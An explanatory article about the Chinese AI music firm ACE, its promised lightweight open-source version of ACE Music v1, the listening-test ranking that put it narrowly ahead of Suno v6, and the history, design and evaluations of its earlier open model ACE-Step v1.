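# The planned open-source lightweight version of ACE Music v1

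## What ACE announced in November 2026

ACE is a Chinese company that makes AI tools for music. Its song generator, ACE Music v1, turns a short description or a set of lyrics into a complete song with vocals. The model runs only on ACE's servers, so people use it through a website. In November 2026 ACE said that before the end of the year it would release a lightweight, open-source version that people could download and run on their own machines.

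The promise is interesting because ACE Music v1 took first place that month for songs with vocals in blind listening tests run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It finished narrowly ahead of Suno v6, the newest model from the American market leader, according to *全球AI音乐榜第一易主！中国黑马首次上榜就干翻Suno* (2026), published on 15 November by the Chinese tech outlet QbitAI (量子位).

Much about the promise remains unclear, including its exact wording and when and where ACE made it. The wording matters because "open-source" and "lightweight" are both broad terms, and one more phrase from ACE could narrow them a lot. Some coverage of the ranking left the promise out. DoNews' *反超Suno，“中国黑马”登顶全球AI音乐榜*, published on 18 November, covered the test, the team and the technology but did not mention an open version.

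ACE announced a lightweight, open-source version of ACE Music v1, due by 31 December 2026. It is unconfirmed whether ACE had put anything online by 6 December. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, is a sensible place to look because it hosts ACE's earlier open models. So is Hugging Face, where developers usually post model weights (the numbers a model learned in training). Weight files that anyone can download and run, published with a licence, would be much better evidence of a release than an announcement alone.

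According to 量子位, a free account on the hosted service currently gets 20 credits a day, enough for ten songs. Downloading a song or using it commercially requires the Creator plan, which costs $9.90 a month and covers up to 500 songs. If ACE released the weights, it could no longer enforce limits like these through its website, though it could still write some of them into the licence.

### The company

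ACE's registered name is Timedomain (时域科技). DoNews, citing a Chinese business registry service, dates the company to 2018 and writes that it has worked ever since on singing synthesis, software that takes notes and lyrics and sings them. The singing work probably began a little later. According to a profile of founder Guo Jing in the magazine China Entrepreneur, 网易's *英语四级没过的“学渣”,做AI音乐登顶全球第一* (2026), Guo and the engineer Zhao Wenxiao spent 2017 and 2018 on a sales chatbot for car dealers and turned to music only after shutting it down at the end of 2018. The songwriter Sheng Cong'er joined as third co-founder in March 2019, and the first product came out in April 2020.

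That product was a phone app in which users drew a melody with a finger and an animated character sang it. It reached about 200,000 daily users in 2022. It was then pulled from distribution after complaints about sensitive songs in its community, which ended the company's chance of raising money. By 2023 ACE had two or three million dollars left.

Professional musicians saved ACE, though it hadn't planned for them as users. They had been using the app to write demos and rework vocals, according to 量子位, so the team rebuilt it as a desktop program, ACE Studio. The recording magazine Sound On Sound, which first looked at ACE Studio in its November 2024 issue, described it as a virtual instrument that produces natural-sounding vocals from notes and lyrics. Version 2 became a fuller music studio, with singing still the main attraction.

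ACE Studio now supports the company financially. 硅星人's *融了4000万美金的AI音乐产品，做出的歌到底啥样？* (2026) reports 100,000 paying users and $2 million in monthly revenue, or roughly $20 per user per month. The profile in 网易 reports a gross margin of about 90% and a staff of about 30, all working remotely. ACE's income therefore doesn't depend on keeping ACE Music v1 to itself, but its small team has several products to maintain and a deadline a few weeks away.

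ACE started work on a model that generates whole songs in March 2025, according to 量子位, which reports that Guo has called the late start his biggest regret. Most of the coverage, including 网易's *登顶全球第一* (2026), says ACE then needed only 18 months to reach the top of the ranking. March 2025 to November 2026 is 20 months, so the figure either covers only the time until the model was ready or is imprecise. ACE was giving models away for most of that time. ACE-Step, the series of downloadable music models it develops with the AI company StepFun, began in May 2025.

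In September 2026 ACE raised nearly $40 million. The financial news service Gelonghui (格隆汇) reported the round on 4 September in *AI音乐公司ACE完成近4000万美元新一轮融资* (2026), citing Shunwei Capital, one of the investors. The others included CCV, Alphaist and an unnamed large strategic investor. The money is mainly for music model research, global hiring and Miya, a new mass-market product. An open release could fall under research, but the report doesn't list one.

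Claims about the size of the round need some care. The profile in 网易 calls it the largest single investment in AI music so far. 量子位, relying on the company, makes a much smaller claim, that ACE is among the best-funded ethnic Chinese teams in the field. The smaller claim is the safer one, given that DoNews puts Suno's funding at $5.4 billion. (That number looks more like a valuation than money raised, but even a small fraction of it would dwarf ACE's round.)

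### Open weights and open source

Developers use "open source" for quite different things. With ordinary software the meaning is fairly settled: anyone may read the source code, change it and pass it on. An AI model has more parts, and a company can publish some and keep the rest:

- The weights, plus the code to run them, let people generate songs on their own hardware. People can also compress the model or build it into other programs.
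- Training code makes it much easier to adapt the model, for example by training a LoRA, a small add-on that shifts a model's style after seeing a few examples. Without official code, volunteers have to write their own, and for popular models they often do.
- Training data would let outsiders rebuild the model or check which recordings went into it.
- The licence sets what people may legally do with all of this. Some licences allow nearly anything, while others rule out commercial use.

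"Open weights" means that anyone can download the weights, even if the code and data aren't released. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more for open-source AI. Its October 2024 definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Many models that their makers call open source don't meet this definition.

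ACE's other open models give some indication of what it means by "open-source". *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents ACE's small model for home computers, has "open-source" in its subtitle. Its abstract lists the code, the weights and a demo as available, but not the training data. ACE Studio is also among the institutions behind M-A-P's *YuE2* (2026), a second open model with a broader release. It includes the song generator, a model that transcribes audio into a score, models that convert music into numerical representations, and a benchmark with its prompts. Its download list doesn't include a training set either.

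ACE has a specific reason to hold back data this time. With users' permission, ACE Studio records how professionals work on a song, such as which takes they delete and which chords they swap. ACE had more than three million such records by September, and 量子位 presents them as the company's main advantage over rivals, since a finished song doesn't show how it was made. Publishing the records would give up that advantage and raise the question of whether users who let ACE record their edits had also agreed to make them public. This reasoning doesn't apply to the weights or the training code, and a release with both but no data would still be useful to nearly everyone who wants to make songs.

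### What "lightweight" measures

For people who run models at home, the limit is usually memory. A graphics card works fastest when the whole model fits into its own memory, called VRAM, and the space the weights need follows from a short sum:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's parameters are its individual weights, counted in billions (B). Each weight commonly takes up 16 bits (2 bytes), so a model with 2B parameters needs about 4 GB. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the model in proportion. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 1 GB.

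| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 2B | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| 3B | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |

Real files are slightly larger because quantized formats usually store a scaling factor for each small group of weights, which the software uses to turn the coarse 4-bit values back into usable numbers. With one 16-bit factor for every 32 weights, storage averages 4.5 bits per weight, and the 2B model takes about 1.1 GB.

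The system also needs working memory, which can be substantial for music. Suppose it includes a planner, a language model that writes out the song before another model produces the sound. (ACE Music v1 writes an editable score first, so the hosted model probably has something similar.) A language model stores data for every token, or small unit of text, that it has written, so its memory use grows as it writes. A hypothetical but realistic planner with 28 layers might store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes a number. That is about 115 kilobytes per token, so a plan of 5,000 tokens would take almost 0.6 GB.

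Decoding the audio also takes memory. Four minutes of stereo sound at 48,000 samples per second is about 23 million numbers. The finished file is small, but the network that produces it holds many intermediate values for each stretch of sound, so programs often decode long songs in pieces.

A system with several networks can also load them one at a time, so that it needs only enough memory for the largest, though this adds some waiting. A VRAM figure alone is therefore hard to interpret. For example, ACE-Step 1.5 runs in under 4 GB, but you can't calculate its parameter count from that unless you know how many bits each weight takes and which parts are in memory at the same time.

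"Lightweight" could also refer to speed. Many audio models start from noise and remove it over a number of steps, and engineers can train a model to use fewer steps. Going from 50 steps to 8 would cut that part of the computation by more than four fifths, but the weights would stay the same size. The change wouldn't help someone whose old graphics card has too little memory to run the model.

Without a parameter count for the hosted model, it is unclear how much smaller a "lightweight" version would be. The hosted model's size can't be inferred from its speed, which depends on ACE's servers as much as on the model. 量子位 found that the website usually returns two songs in under a minute, but a large model on expensive hardware could be just as quick.

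ACE could make the lightweight version in several ways, and the choice would affect its quality. It could quantize the existing weights, in which case the download would be the same model at lower precision and might sound nearly identical. It could use distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate the larger one. Or it could train a small model from scratch with the same general method, and then "version of ACE Music v1" would mean only that the two models were built in a similar way. In all of these cases, the model that placed first in the listening tests is the hosted one. It led Suno v6 by 16 points, which even DoNews, in an admiring article, called slight and partly luck, so a small loss of quality would be enough to erase the lead.

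### What ACE has yet to specify

The table compares what is known about the planned version with what 量子位 reported about the hosted one. "Unknown" means that ACE has made no known statement on the point. The right-hand column is not a prediction about the planned version.

| Detail | Planned open version | Hosted ACE Music v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Before the end of 2026 | Already online |
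| Parameter count | Unknown | Unknown |
| Memory needed | "Lightweight", no figure | Irrelevant to users, since ACE runs it |
| Weights | Implied by "open source" | Not public |
| Licence | Unknown | Commercial use requires the paid plan |
| Training code | Unknown | Not public |
| Training data | Unknown | ACE holds over 3 million editing records |
| Languages | Unknown | English, Chinese and several others |
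| Song length | Unknown | At least five minutes |
| Editing functions | Unknown | Own lyrics, style, melody and chords; editable score |

The licence probably matters most to people who want to earn money with the model. If it forbids commercial use, the free download could be useless to a café owner who wants background music or a developer building a paid app, though hobbyists would barely notice.

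When 量子位's reviewer tried the hosted model, the Chinese songs came out weaker than the foreign ones. The article attributes this to scarce singing data and the difficulty of setting a tonal language to a melody, though the reviewer admitted to being a poor judge of languages they didn't speak. If the full model is uneven in this way, users won't learn much from a list of languages the lightweight version supports, and will have to listen for themselves.

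The five-minute figure comes from a demonstration in which ACE's team asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a medley of Chinese pop classics from around 2000. Claude picked out choruses from eight songs, matched their tempo and key, wrote an 88-bar score and had ACE Music turn it into a five-minute track. This shows what the hosted system can do when a capable assistant directs it. Five minutes isn't a stated maximum, and the demonstration doesn't show how long a song the lightweight version could keep coherent.

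Editing is the hardest row to fill in, because the website doesn't separate the model's abilities from features built around it. Users can hum a tune, play a few notes on a keyboard, or upload a picture or video and get a song to match. An assistant also helps with lyrics. Some of these functions may depend on separate models, which a download of the song generator alone would not include. The editable score matters most, because it would let people change a chord or a rhythm at home and generate the song again from the corrected score. Without it, users would get a generator that works from prompts and lyrics, which the earlier ACE-Step models already offer for free.

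## ACE Music v1, the model the open version would come from

ACE calls its method Symbolic CoT. CoT is short for chain of thought, a technique in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In ACE Music v1, the intermediate step is the editable score, which records the song's notes, beats and chords as symbols. According to 量子位, most music models go straight from prompt to audio, so a user who dislikes one chord has almost no way to change only that chord.

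### From score to audio

Scores suit language models because they are short and made of symbols. A chord takes up a few characters in a score, whereas no single number among the millions in an audio file represents one. DoNews reports that assistants built on Claude or OpenAI's GPT models can write a score, revise it and then call ACE Music to turn it into a song.

Claude's medley of Chinese pop classics is the clearest example so far. Claude researched the songs online, among them 晴天 (*Sunny Day*) and 童话 (*Fairy Tale*), and planned the transitions between them. The user only had to describe the result they wanted. Claude's score has 88 bars. If each bar has four beats, the score would fill the five-minute track at about 70 beats a minute, a normal tempo for a ballad. So it probably covered the whole track, leaving no long stretches for ACE Music to invent. Each of the eight songs gets 11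 bars on average, enough for a short chorus and a transition.

ACE ran this demonstration itself, and it is unclear how many attempts it took or how closely the audio follows a score in general. If a user changes one chord and generates the song again, the new recording might have a slightly different singer or drum sound. For small repairs, the model would have to keep everything else the same, and ACE hasn't shown how well it does that.

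Notes, beats and chords also leave out much of what people hear in a song, such as the tone of the voice or the distortion on a guitar, so the audio stage has to supply it. Two models could therefore produce very different audio from the same score, and a lightweight version could generate excellent scores but turn them into poor audio.

量子位 and DoNews both describe Symbolic CoT as ACE's original invention. That needs a small qualification, since in September M-A-P's open model YuE2 was already writing an editable score before generating the audio. ACE Studio had a part in YuE2, and ACE's chief scientist, Ruibin Yuan, led both the original YuE and ChatMusician, a language model that composes music as text. Since the general idea is already public, ACE would give away less by including the score stage in an open release.

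### What ACE has not disclosed

ACE has published no known technical report on ACE Music v1. For the smaller ACE-Step 1.5, by contrast, Gong and colleagues wrote one. Besides the parameter count, at least four things about the hosted model are unclear:

- Whether one network writes both the score and the audio, or two networks share the work.
- What kind of network produces the audio. It could be a diffusion model, which starts from noise, or a language model that writes sound piece by piece.
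- Which notation the scores use. YuE2 uses ABC, a plain-text format that any text editor can open. A private format would be much less convenient for people working at home.
- What ACE trained the model on, including whether the editing records from ACE Studio played any part.

Without these details, it's hard to know why the model does well. The reason might be the score, better singing data, or eight years of work on synthetic voices. The standard test is an ablation, in which engineers remove one component and measure how much worse the system gets. ACE has published no known ablation of the score stage.

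If the quality of ACE Music v1 comes mainly from good scores, the smaller open version could keep much of it, because a score is a short text that even a small language model can write. If the quality comes from a large audio network that produces unusually good singing, shrinking that network would probably lower the quality.

### How the listening test works

The best outside evidence on the model is the ranking by Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, an evaluator listens to two tracks that different models generated from the same prompt and picks one. The evaluator must hear at least ten seconds of each track before voting, and the models' names stay hidden until after the vote.

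Artificial Analysis lets anyone vote on its public website, but the scores come only from what it calls "validated private evaluators". This makes it harder for a company's fans to raise its ranking, but it also makes the result depend on the taste of a group whose size and musical background are unclear.

Artificial Analysis also adjusts every track towards the same loudness, since people tend to prefer the louder of two recordings, and converts them to the same file format. Each model makes one track per prompt, about three minutes long, so companies can't submit the best of several attempts.

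Some of the other rules affect what the scores mean for the planned open version:

- The models write their own lyrics. A model with a good lyricist gains votes that have nothing to do with its singing, and someone who brings their own lyrics wouldn't benefit from that.
- Ten seconds is about 6% of a three-minute track. Evaluators may listen for longer, but one who stops at the minimum could vote on a song from the vocal list before the singing has properly started.
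- User-submitted prompts are between 25 and 200 characters long, which is a sentence or two. The test doesn't cover editing a score or following a detailed arrangement.

The ten-second rule may even work against ACE. Planning a song in advance should help most with things that take minutes to notice, such as a chorus that comes back properly. A voter who listens for ten seconds can't reward that. (The opposite is also possible. ACE's singing may make such a good first impression that short listening helps it.)

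*Music Arena* (2025), a paper about a voting site separate from Artificial Analysis's site of the same name, calls listening studies the gold standard for evaluating music generators but says they are hard to compare because their protocols differ. A score of 1160 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores from the same list.

### The scores and their margins

网易 reports the top four on the vocal list after ACE Music v1 joined it. The margins in the table come from a 3 November copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* list, before ACE Music v1 appeared on it.

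| Model | Score on 3 November | 95% margin | Score after ACE's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Music v1 | Not yet listed | Unknown | 1160 |
| Suno v6 | 1144 | ±18 | 1144 |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | ±18 | 1132 |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | ±18 | 1101 |

Suno v6's margin runs from 1126 to 1162, so ACE's 1160 falls just inside it. The 12-point gap between second and third place is too small to settle the order of the two Suno models, and in early November Artificial Analysis gave both a possible rank of first or second. Exceeding that gap is therefore not a good reason to call ACE's 16-point lead substantial, as 网易 does.

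The lead also applies only to songs with vocals. DoNews points out that ACE won in its own speciality, and reports that Suno v6 was first on the instrumental list with 1148 points. It is unclear whether ACE Music v1 is on that list or where it would rank.

On 23 September, before Suno v6 had an entry, Mureka V9 led Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* with 1177 points. Suno V5.5 was second with 1171, a gap well within the margins of error. This ranking is hard to reconcile with 网易's claim that Suno's flagship had led Artificial Analysis' music lists ever since it joined them. Some of the excitement rests on the similar idea that nobody had beaten Suno before. The September scores can't be compared with the 1148 from November, because the older list used Google's Lyria 2 as its reference point and the newer one may use a different model.

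### What a lead of 16 points means

Artificial Analysis calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise votes into a ranking. It gives each music model a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Artificial Analysis finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, then converts them into numbers that look like the Elo ratings used in chess.

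On the usual Elo scale, the conversion works like this:

expected share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

With a 16-point lead over Suno v6, ACE Music v1 should win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.04)), or about 52.3%, of their direct comparisons. In 1,000 votes, that would be 523 to 477. Against Mureka V9.5, which is 59 points behind, ACE should win about 58%.

The 400 in this formula is an assumption, because the published method mentions only an "Elo-like range" without a number. Pixazo's *The AI Model*, a page from a vendor that republishes arena scores, says a 100-point lead means winning roughly 64% of the time, which matches the 400-point scale. But the page explains Elo in general, so it is weak evidence about this particular list.

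The error margins offer a better check. The list fixes one model, MiniMax Music 3.0, at exactly 1000, so every other model's margin is really the uncertainty of its distance from MiniMax. For two closely matched models with N votes each, statistics gives an approximate standard error for that distance:

standard error = √(8 / N) × 400 / ln(10)

Artificial Analysis lists a little over 3,000 samples for most models. If each sample is one vote, the usual 400-point scale gives a standard error of about 9 points and a 95% margin of about 17, close to the listed margin of 18. A 200-point scale would give a margin of about 9, and an 800-point scale about 35. So the scale is almost certainly the usual one, and 52.3% is the right figure.

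By the same formula, if ACE Music v1 had as many votes as Suno v6, the margin on the gap between them would also be about 18 points, and the true gap could be anything from 2 points in Suno's favour to 34 in ACE's. As a newcomer, ACE may well have fewer votes, and with 1,000 the margin would grow to about 25 points. In either case there is roughly a 90 to 95% chance that ACE is ahead, which is a little short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A 16-point lead would meet that standard with nearly 4,000 votes for each model.

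### What reviewers heard

Reviewers can test things that the votes don't cover, though their methods are much less rigorous. ACE's website returns two songs for each request, and 量子位's reviewer kept the better one. If quality varies randomly from song to song, picking the better of two raises the average by a little over half a standard deviation. This makes the reviews more favorable to ACE than the listening test, which uses one attempt from each model.

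量子位 compared ACE Music v1 with Suno v6 on math rock (a style with constantly shifting rhythms), K-pop and roots reggae. The reviewer found ACE's voices more natural, especially in the K-pop song, and thought Suno's sounded slightly electronic. But the reviewer had trouble choosing several times, which is consistent with a 52.3% win rate.

网易 tried the model on a ballad, a funk track and a K-pop dance song. It praised how the guitar, keyboard and bass fitted together in the funk track, and the quick changes between singers in the K-pop song. These are popular styles with plenty of recordings to learn from, so the trial doesn't show much about the model's limits.

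Niche genres are a more demanding test for a music generator. 量子位 asked for African instruments, experimental space rock and a sacred choir, and the reviewer liked all three. However, two of the three pieces had no singing, and the reviewer was a casual listener. Someone who plays those African instruments might have noticed mistakes that the reviewer didn't. The restaurant music sounded so familiar that the reviewer wondered whether they had heard it in a clothes shop, though that's probably fine for a restaurant.

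Of the weak spots, Chinese singing was tested most reliably, because the reviewer is a native speaker and could judge the words. As a hard case, the reviewer asked for a Chinese rap with very dense lyrics. The pronunciation was clear and the hook was catchy.

That is encouraging, but rap avoids most of the difficulty of fitting a tonal language to a melody, because a rapper can keep the natural pitch of speech. A slow Chinese ballad would be a better test. The ranking may not reflect any weakness in Chinese, because Artificial Analysis breaks results down by genre but not by language, and it is unclear how many prompts, if any, ask for Chinese.

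### Why the score does not carry over to a smaller model

If ACE changes the weights to make a lighter model, the new model will make different tracks, and nobody has voted on those.

Suno's v6 generation, for example, consists of three models, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026): v6, v6-wild and the free v6-mini. v6 and v6-mini have separate entries on the vocal list, and v6-wild wasn't on it in early November. The flagship's 1144 points shouldn't be attributed to v6-wild just because the two have similar names.

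The mini model is only 12 points behind the flagship, which is also a hopeful sign for ACE. The gaps between other companies' models vary more. On the same list, Mureka V9.5 was 39 points ahead of Mureka V9, while Google's Lyria 3.5 and Lyria 3 Pro were only 3 points apart. As far as is known, none of these pairs is a large model and a compressed copy of it, so the gaps can't be used to predict how much ACE's lightweight version would lose.

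The table shows hypothetical drops for ACE, each of which would bring it level with a model already on the list.

| Drop from 1160 | New score | Expected share of votes against Suno v6 | Level with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1160 | 52.3% | No other model |
| 16 points | 1144 | 50.0% | Suno v6 |
| 28 points | 1132 | 48.3% | Suno v6-mini |
| 59 points | 1101 | 43.8% | Mureka V9.5 |
| 160 points | 1000 | 30.4% | MiniMax Music 3.0 |

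A drop of 59 points would move ACE out of the top position and probably disappoint people who had read the headlines. But listeners would still prefer it to Suno v6 in more than four out of ten comparisons, which would be very good for a model people can run at home. A drop of 160 points would be much more noticeable, since listeners would prefer Suno about seven times out of ten.

The lightweight version could get its own score, but it might not qualify for the vocal list. Artificial Analysis typically tests models that run on a provider's servers, so a company might have to host the downloaded weights first. The model would also have to write its own lyrics, so it won't qualify if ACE releases only the part that turns finished lyrics into a song.

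## ACE-Step v1, the first open model (May 2025)

ACE-Step v1 and ACE Music v1 are easy to confuse. Anyone has been able to download ACE-Step v1 since 6 May 2025, while ACE Music v1 is the hosted model that topped the vocal ranking in November 2026. ACE added to the confusion because the README, or instruction page, that Gong and colleagues published with ACE-Step 1.5 links to ACE Music's website as the place to try ACE-Step online. Someone who used that site in the spring of 2026 was therefore probably hearing a different model from the one that later beat Suno v6.

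ACE Studio and StepFun led the ACE-Step project together. In the technical report, *ACE-Step*, Gong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) thank StepFun for providing computing power and storage and for organising the listening tests. All five authors work at ACE Studio. Junmin Gong did most of the technical work, including the algorithm, training, code release and web page.

Training the main model took about 11 days on 120 A100s, a type of data-centre graphics card, and training the network that compresses the audio took another five. Together that is roughly 46,000 card-hours, which would cost less than $100,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. So cost alone probably wouldn't stop ACE from training a new small model for the planned open version.

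### How the model makes a song

A song's raw audio contains too many numbers for a large network to handle directly, so ACE-Step v1 works on a compressed form of the sound. For training, the team first turned each song into a mel-spectrogram, a picture of how loud each band of pitches is at each moment. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and restore it, then shrank the picture eightfold in both time and pitch. A four-minute song becomes a sequence of 2,584 positions, each holding a small set of numbers. The team had first tried 32-fold compression, but the sound was unacceptably poor.

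A diffusion transformer with about 3.5B parameters learned to produce songs in this compressed form. During training, the team mixed real songs with random noise in varying proportions:

noisy version = (1 − σ) × song + σ × noise

At σ = 0 the mixture is all song, and at σ = 1 it is all noise. The network receives the mixture, a text description and the lyrics, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the song. With a correct prediction, simple arithmetic recovers the song:

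song = noisy version − σ × (noise − song)

Suppose one number in the song is 2, the noise is 6 and σ is 0.5. The mixture is 4, the difference between the noise and the song is 4, and 4 − 0.5 × 4 gives 2 again.

To make a song, the program starts from pure noise. The first prediction is poor because many different songs would fit the prompt, so the program moves only a small way in the predicted direction and runs the network again. It usually repeats this 27 or 60 times. The decoder half of the autoencoder then restores the spectrogram, and a vocoder network from the company Fish Audio turns it into sound.

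Lyrics were the hardest part because the input doesn't specify when the singer should start each word, so the network has to learn the timing. To help with this, Gong and colleagues compared the network's internal features during training with those of two existing models, one for music and one for speech, and penalised differences. When they trained without this penalty, the singing matched the lyrics much less closely.

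For the last 100,000 training steps, the team nearly switched off the speech part of the guidance because it could suppress the instruments. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiffRhythm 2*, a report on a rival open model, that the guidance made ACE-Step's music significantly worse. Their argument is plausible because they found in their own experiments that training for accurate lyrics often hurt musicality, though those experiments didn't test ACE-Step directly.

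ACE-Step v1 users edit the recording itself, since the program doesn't write an editable score as ACE Music v1 does. They can "repaint" a stretch of the recording, which means the program adds noise to that stretch and regenerates it while keeping the rest. They can also change a few words of the lyrics at a time, or extend a song at either end. The team hadn't trained the network specifically to extend songs, which probably explains some of the unnatural joins they acknowledged.

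### Why it was fast

The main open alternative at the time was YuE, which generates audio one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the steps have to run in sequence. At a hypothetical 50 tokens per second of music, a four-minute song would take 12,000 steps. ACE-Step v1 updates the whole song at every step and needs 27 or 60 steps. Each one takes much more computation, but a graphics card can do most of it in parallel.

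The transformer's design also helps. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so doubling the length of a song quadruples that part of the work. ACE-Step v1 uses a "linear" variant, in which that part only doubles.

ACE Studio and StepFun's *ACE-Step* (2025), the official model card, gives speeds as multiples of real time. Converted to waiting times for a four-minute song, they look like this:

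| Hardware | 27 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 7 seconds | 15 seconds |
| A100 (data-centre card) | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
| RTX 3090 (older gaming card) | 19 seconds | 37 seconds |
| MacBook with M2 Max chip | 1 minute 46 seconds | 3 minutes 53 seconds |

On the same RTX 4090, YuE ran at 0.083 times real time, so the same song would take about 48 minutes, about 188 times as long as with ACE-Step v1. The technical report's abstract gives a speed advantage of only 15 times over models of YuE's type, and it is unclear where that number comes from. DiffRhythm, another diffusion model, ran at about two thirds of ACE-Step's speed, even though it had only 1B parameters.

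Memory was a bigger obstacle for home users at first. The transformer's weights alone fill a 6.61 GB file in ACE-Step's download folder, about what 3.3B parameters need at 16 bits each. Four days after the release, an update cut maximum VRAM use to 8 GB, according to ACE-Step's README. The recommended settings keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory until the graphics card uses it, so people with small cards may have waited longer than the times in the table.

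### How good the songs were

StepFun ran a blind test in which 32 people rated songs on a five-point scale. Seven were music professionals, seven were enthusiasts and the rest were general listeners. After conversion to a 100-point scale, ACE-Step v1 scored about 78 for musicality and 80 to 85 for emotion, originality and sound quality. Suno v3 scored around 70 to 75.

This is weak evidence that ACE-Step was better than Suno. A co-developer ran the test, which left out Suno v3.5 and v4, although both already existed. Based on user feedback, Gong and colleagues placed their own model between v3 and v3.5. The test also gave Udio v1, another commercial generator, less than 15 points in every category, which is hard to believe because Udio v1 came first in the same report's automatic test of how well songs matched the requested style. Converting the scores to a 100-point scale may have exaggerated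 small differences.

Two later tests by teams with competing models were less favorable to ACE-Step. Jiang and colleagues asked ten listeners with professional music backgrounds to rate songs from 1 to 5. ACE-Step averaged 3.55 overall, against 3.92 for Suno v4.5, a gap about twice ACE-Step's margin of error. It scored almost the same as LeVo, an open model linked to Tencent. But in the listening test in *LeVo* (2025), ACE-Step scored 2.26 overall, below YuE and DiffRhythm.

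| Test in *LeVo*, scores from 1 to 5 | ACE-Step v1 | YuE | DiffRhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.26 | 2.45 | 2.60 |
| Harmony | 3.30 | 2.94 | 3.22 |
| Audio quality | 2.36 | 3.08 | 3.09 |
| Lyrics | 2.22 | 2.41 | 2.69 |

The 3.55 and the 2.26 aren't comparable because the listeners and songs were different. But the low score for audio quality is credible because ACE's own measurements support it. The team compressed and restored 20 real songs without generating anything new, and its autoencoder distorted them more than DiffRhythm's did on all three distance measures. Even a perfect diffusion transformer would have had to pass its songs through that autoencoder's decoder.

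ACE-Step v1's vocals probably matched the lyrics less well than the first report implied. In that 2025 report, Gong and colleagues wrote that the model performed well on a measure of lyric alignment based on speech recognition. In their report on ACE-Step 1.5, they used a different measure of their own, on which v1 scored 0.9, ACE-Step 1.5 scored 26.3 and Suno v4.5 scored 32.7.

ACE was fairly open about the model's other weaknesses:

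- The quality varied a lot from one attempt to the next. The team compared this to "gacha", a type of game in which players pay for random prizes. It matters less when each attempt takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but someone still has to listen to the results.
- The singing was coarse and lacked nuance.
- Songs longer than five minutes could lose their structure. The longest pieces in training lasted about four minutes, which may be why.
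- Rare instruments, less common languages and Chinese rap came out worse. The model supported 19 languages, but most of the training music was in English.

### What ACE released

The release was generous, apart from the training data.

| Part | Available? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, from 6 May 2025 |
| Code for generating and editing songs | Yes |
| Training code | Yes, including code for training LoRAs |
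| LoRA for Chinese rap | Yes, from 12 May 2025 |
| Technical report | Yes, from June 2025 |
| Training data | No |

ACE-Step v1 has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use the model commercially, modify it and pass it on as long as they keep the required notices. If the planned open version has the same licence, the café owner and the app developer could both use it. But ACE now charges for commercial use of ACE Music v1, which gives it a reason it didn't have in 2025 to choose stricter terms.

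An open licence doesn't settle every copyright question. The README warns that songs could accidentally infringe copyright if they sound too much like existing ones, and tells users to check that their songs are original. This is hard to check without knowing what music the model was trained on. Gong and colleagues report training it on 1.8 million pieces, or about 100,000 hours of music, but *Music Arena* points out that they give only the quantity, not the source. Many of the pieces were probably published songs, because the team matched transcribed vocals against existing lyric databases. Without the sources, outsiders couldn't assemble an equivalent collection, so ACE-Step v1 probably doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

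### What people built with it

The team wanted to create a "Stable Diffusion moment" for music. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, its open weights led volunteers to make thousands of add-ons. ACE-Step v1 attracted developers quickly, though on a much smaller scale. By 12 May 2025, its GitHub page had 1,674 stars (similar to bookmarks) and developers had copied the code 127 times, according to *ACE-Step*, its entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. The model card lists seven adapters (such as LoRAs), two fine-tuned versions, two quantized versions and 25 online apps.

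ComfyUI, a popular program for running image and audio models at home, added support in the week of the release. In the comments on its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Moment of Audio??*, one user found the model very fast on an RTX 3090 but called the audio low quality, and hoped not to need a Suno subscription the following year. Another, running it on a 12 GB RTX 3060, described the music as garbled. Turning down the vocals made the music clearer but the lyrics much worse. These are only two early comments, but they fit the weaknesses found in the formal tests.

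A volunteer also wrote an extension for ComfyUI with repainting, remixing and lyric editing. By 14 May, two days after ACE released the Chinese rap LoRA, the extension could load it. ACE-Step's page for this LoRA recommends it for Chinese songs in general, because it improved pronunciation as well as rap style. A similar LoRA could help the planned version if that version inherits the uneven Chinese singing of ACE Music v1 and ACE releases weights people can train on.

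Researchers have used the weights in ways that a website wouldn't allow. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) describes changing the numbers inside ACE-Step and two other models while they generate music, to control things like tempo or whether the singer is female. Changing only a few selected layers worked better than changing all of them. The Music Arena team connected ACE-Step to its voting site, but had to use OpenAI's GPT-4o for the lyrics because ACE-Step can't write them.

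### What version 1.5 replaced

The most important replacement was the autoencoder. A mel-spectrogram records loudness but discards phase, the exact timing of the sound waves, so the vocoder has to estimate it. ACE-Step 1.5 compresses the waveform directly. The team had tried this for v1, but the voices had high-frequency artifacts and there wasn't time to fix them. Version 1.5 also added a planner, which can write the lyrics.

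In May 2025 the README listed version 1.5 as a future release, and a month later ACE's technical report described plans for a better autoencoder, more training data, reinforcement learning and proper training for edits. ACE had delivered all of them by February 2026. This is a good sign for the planned open version, although ACE has set a date for that release and hadn't set one for any of the earlier improvements.

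## ACE-Step 1.5, the small model for home computers (2026)

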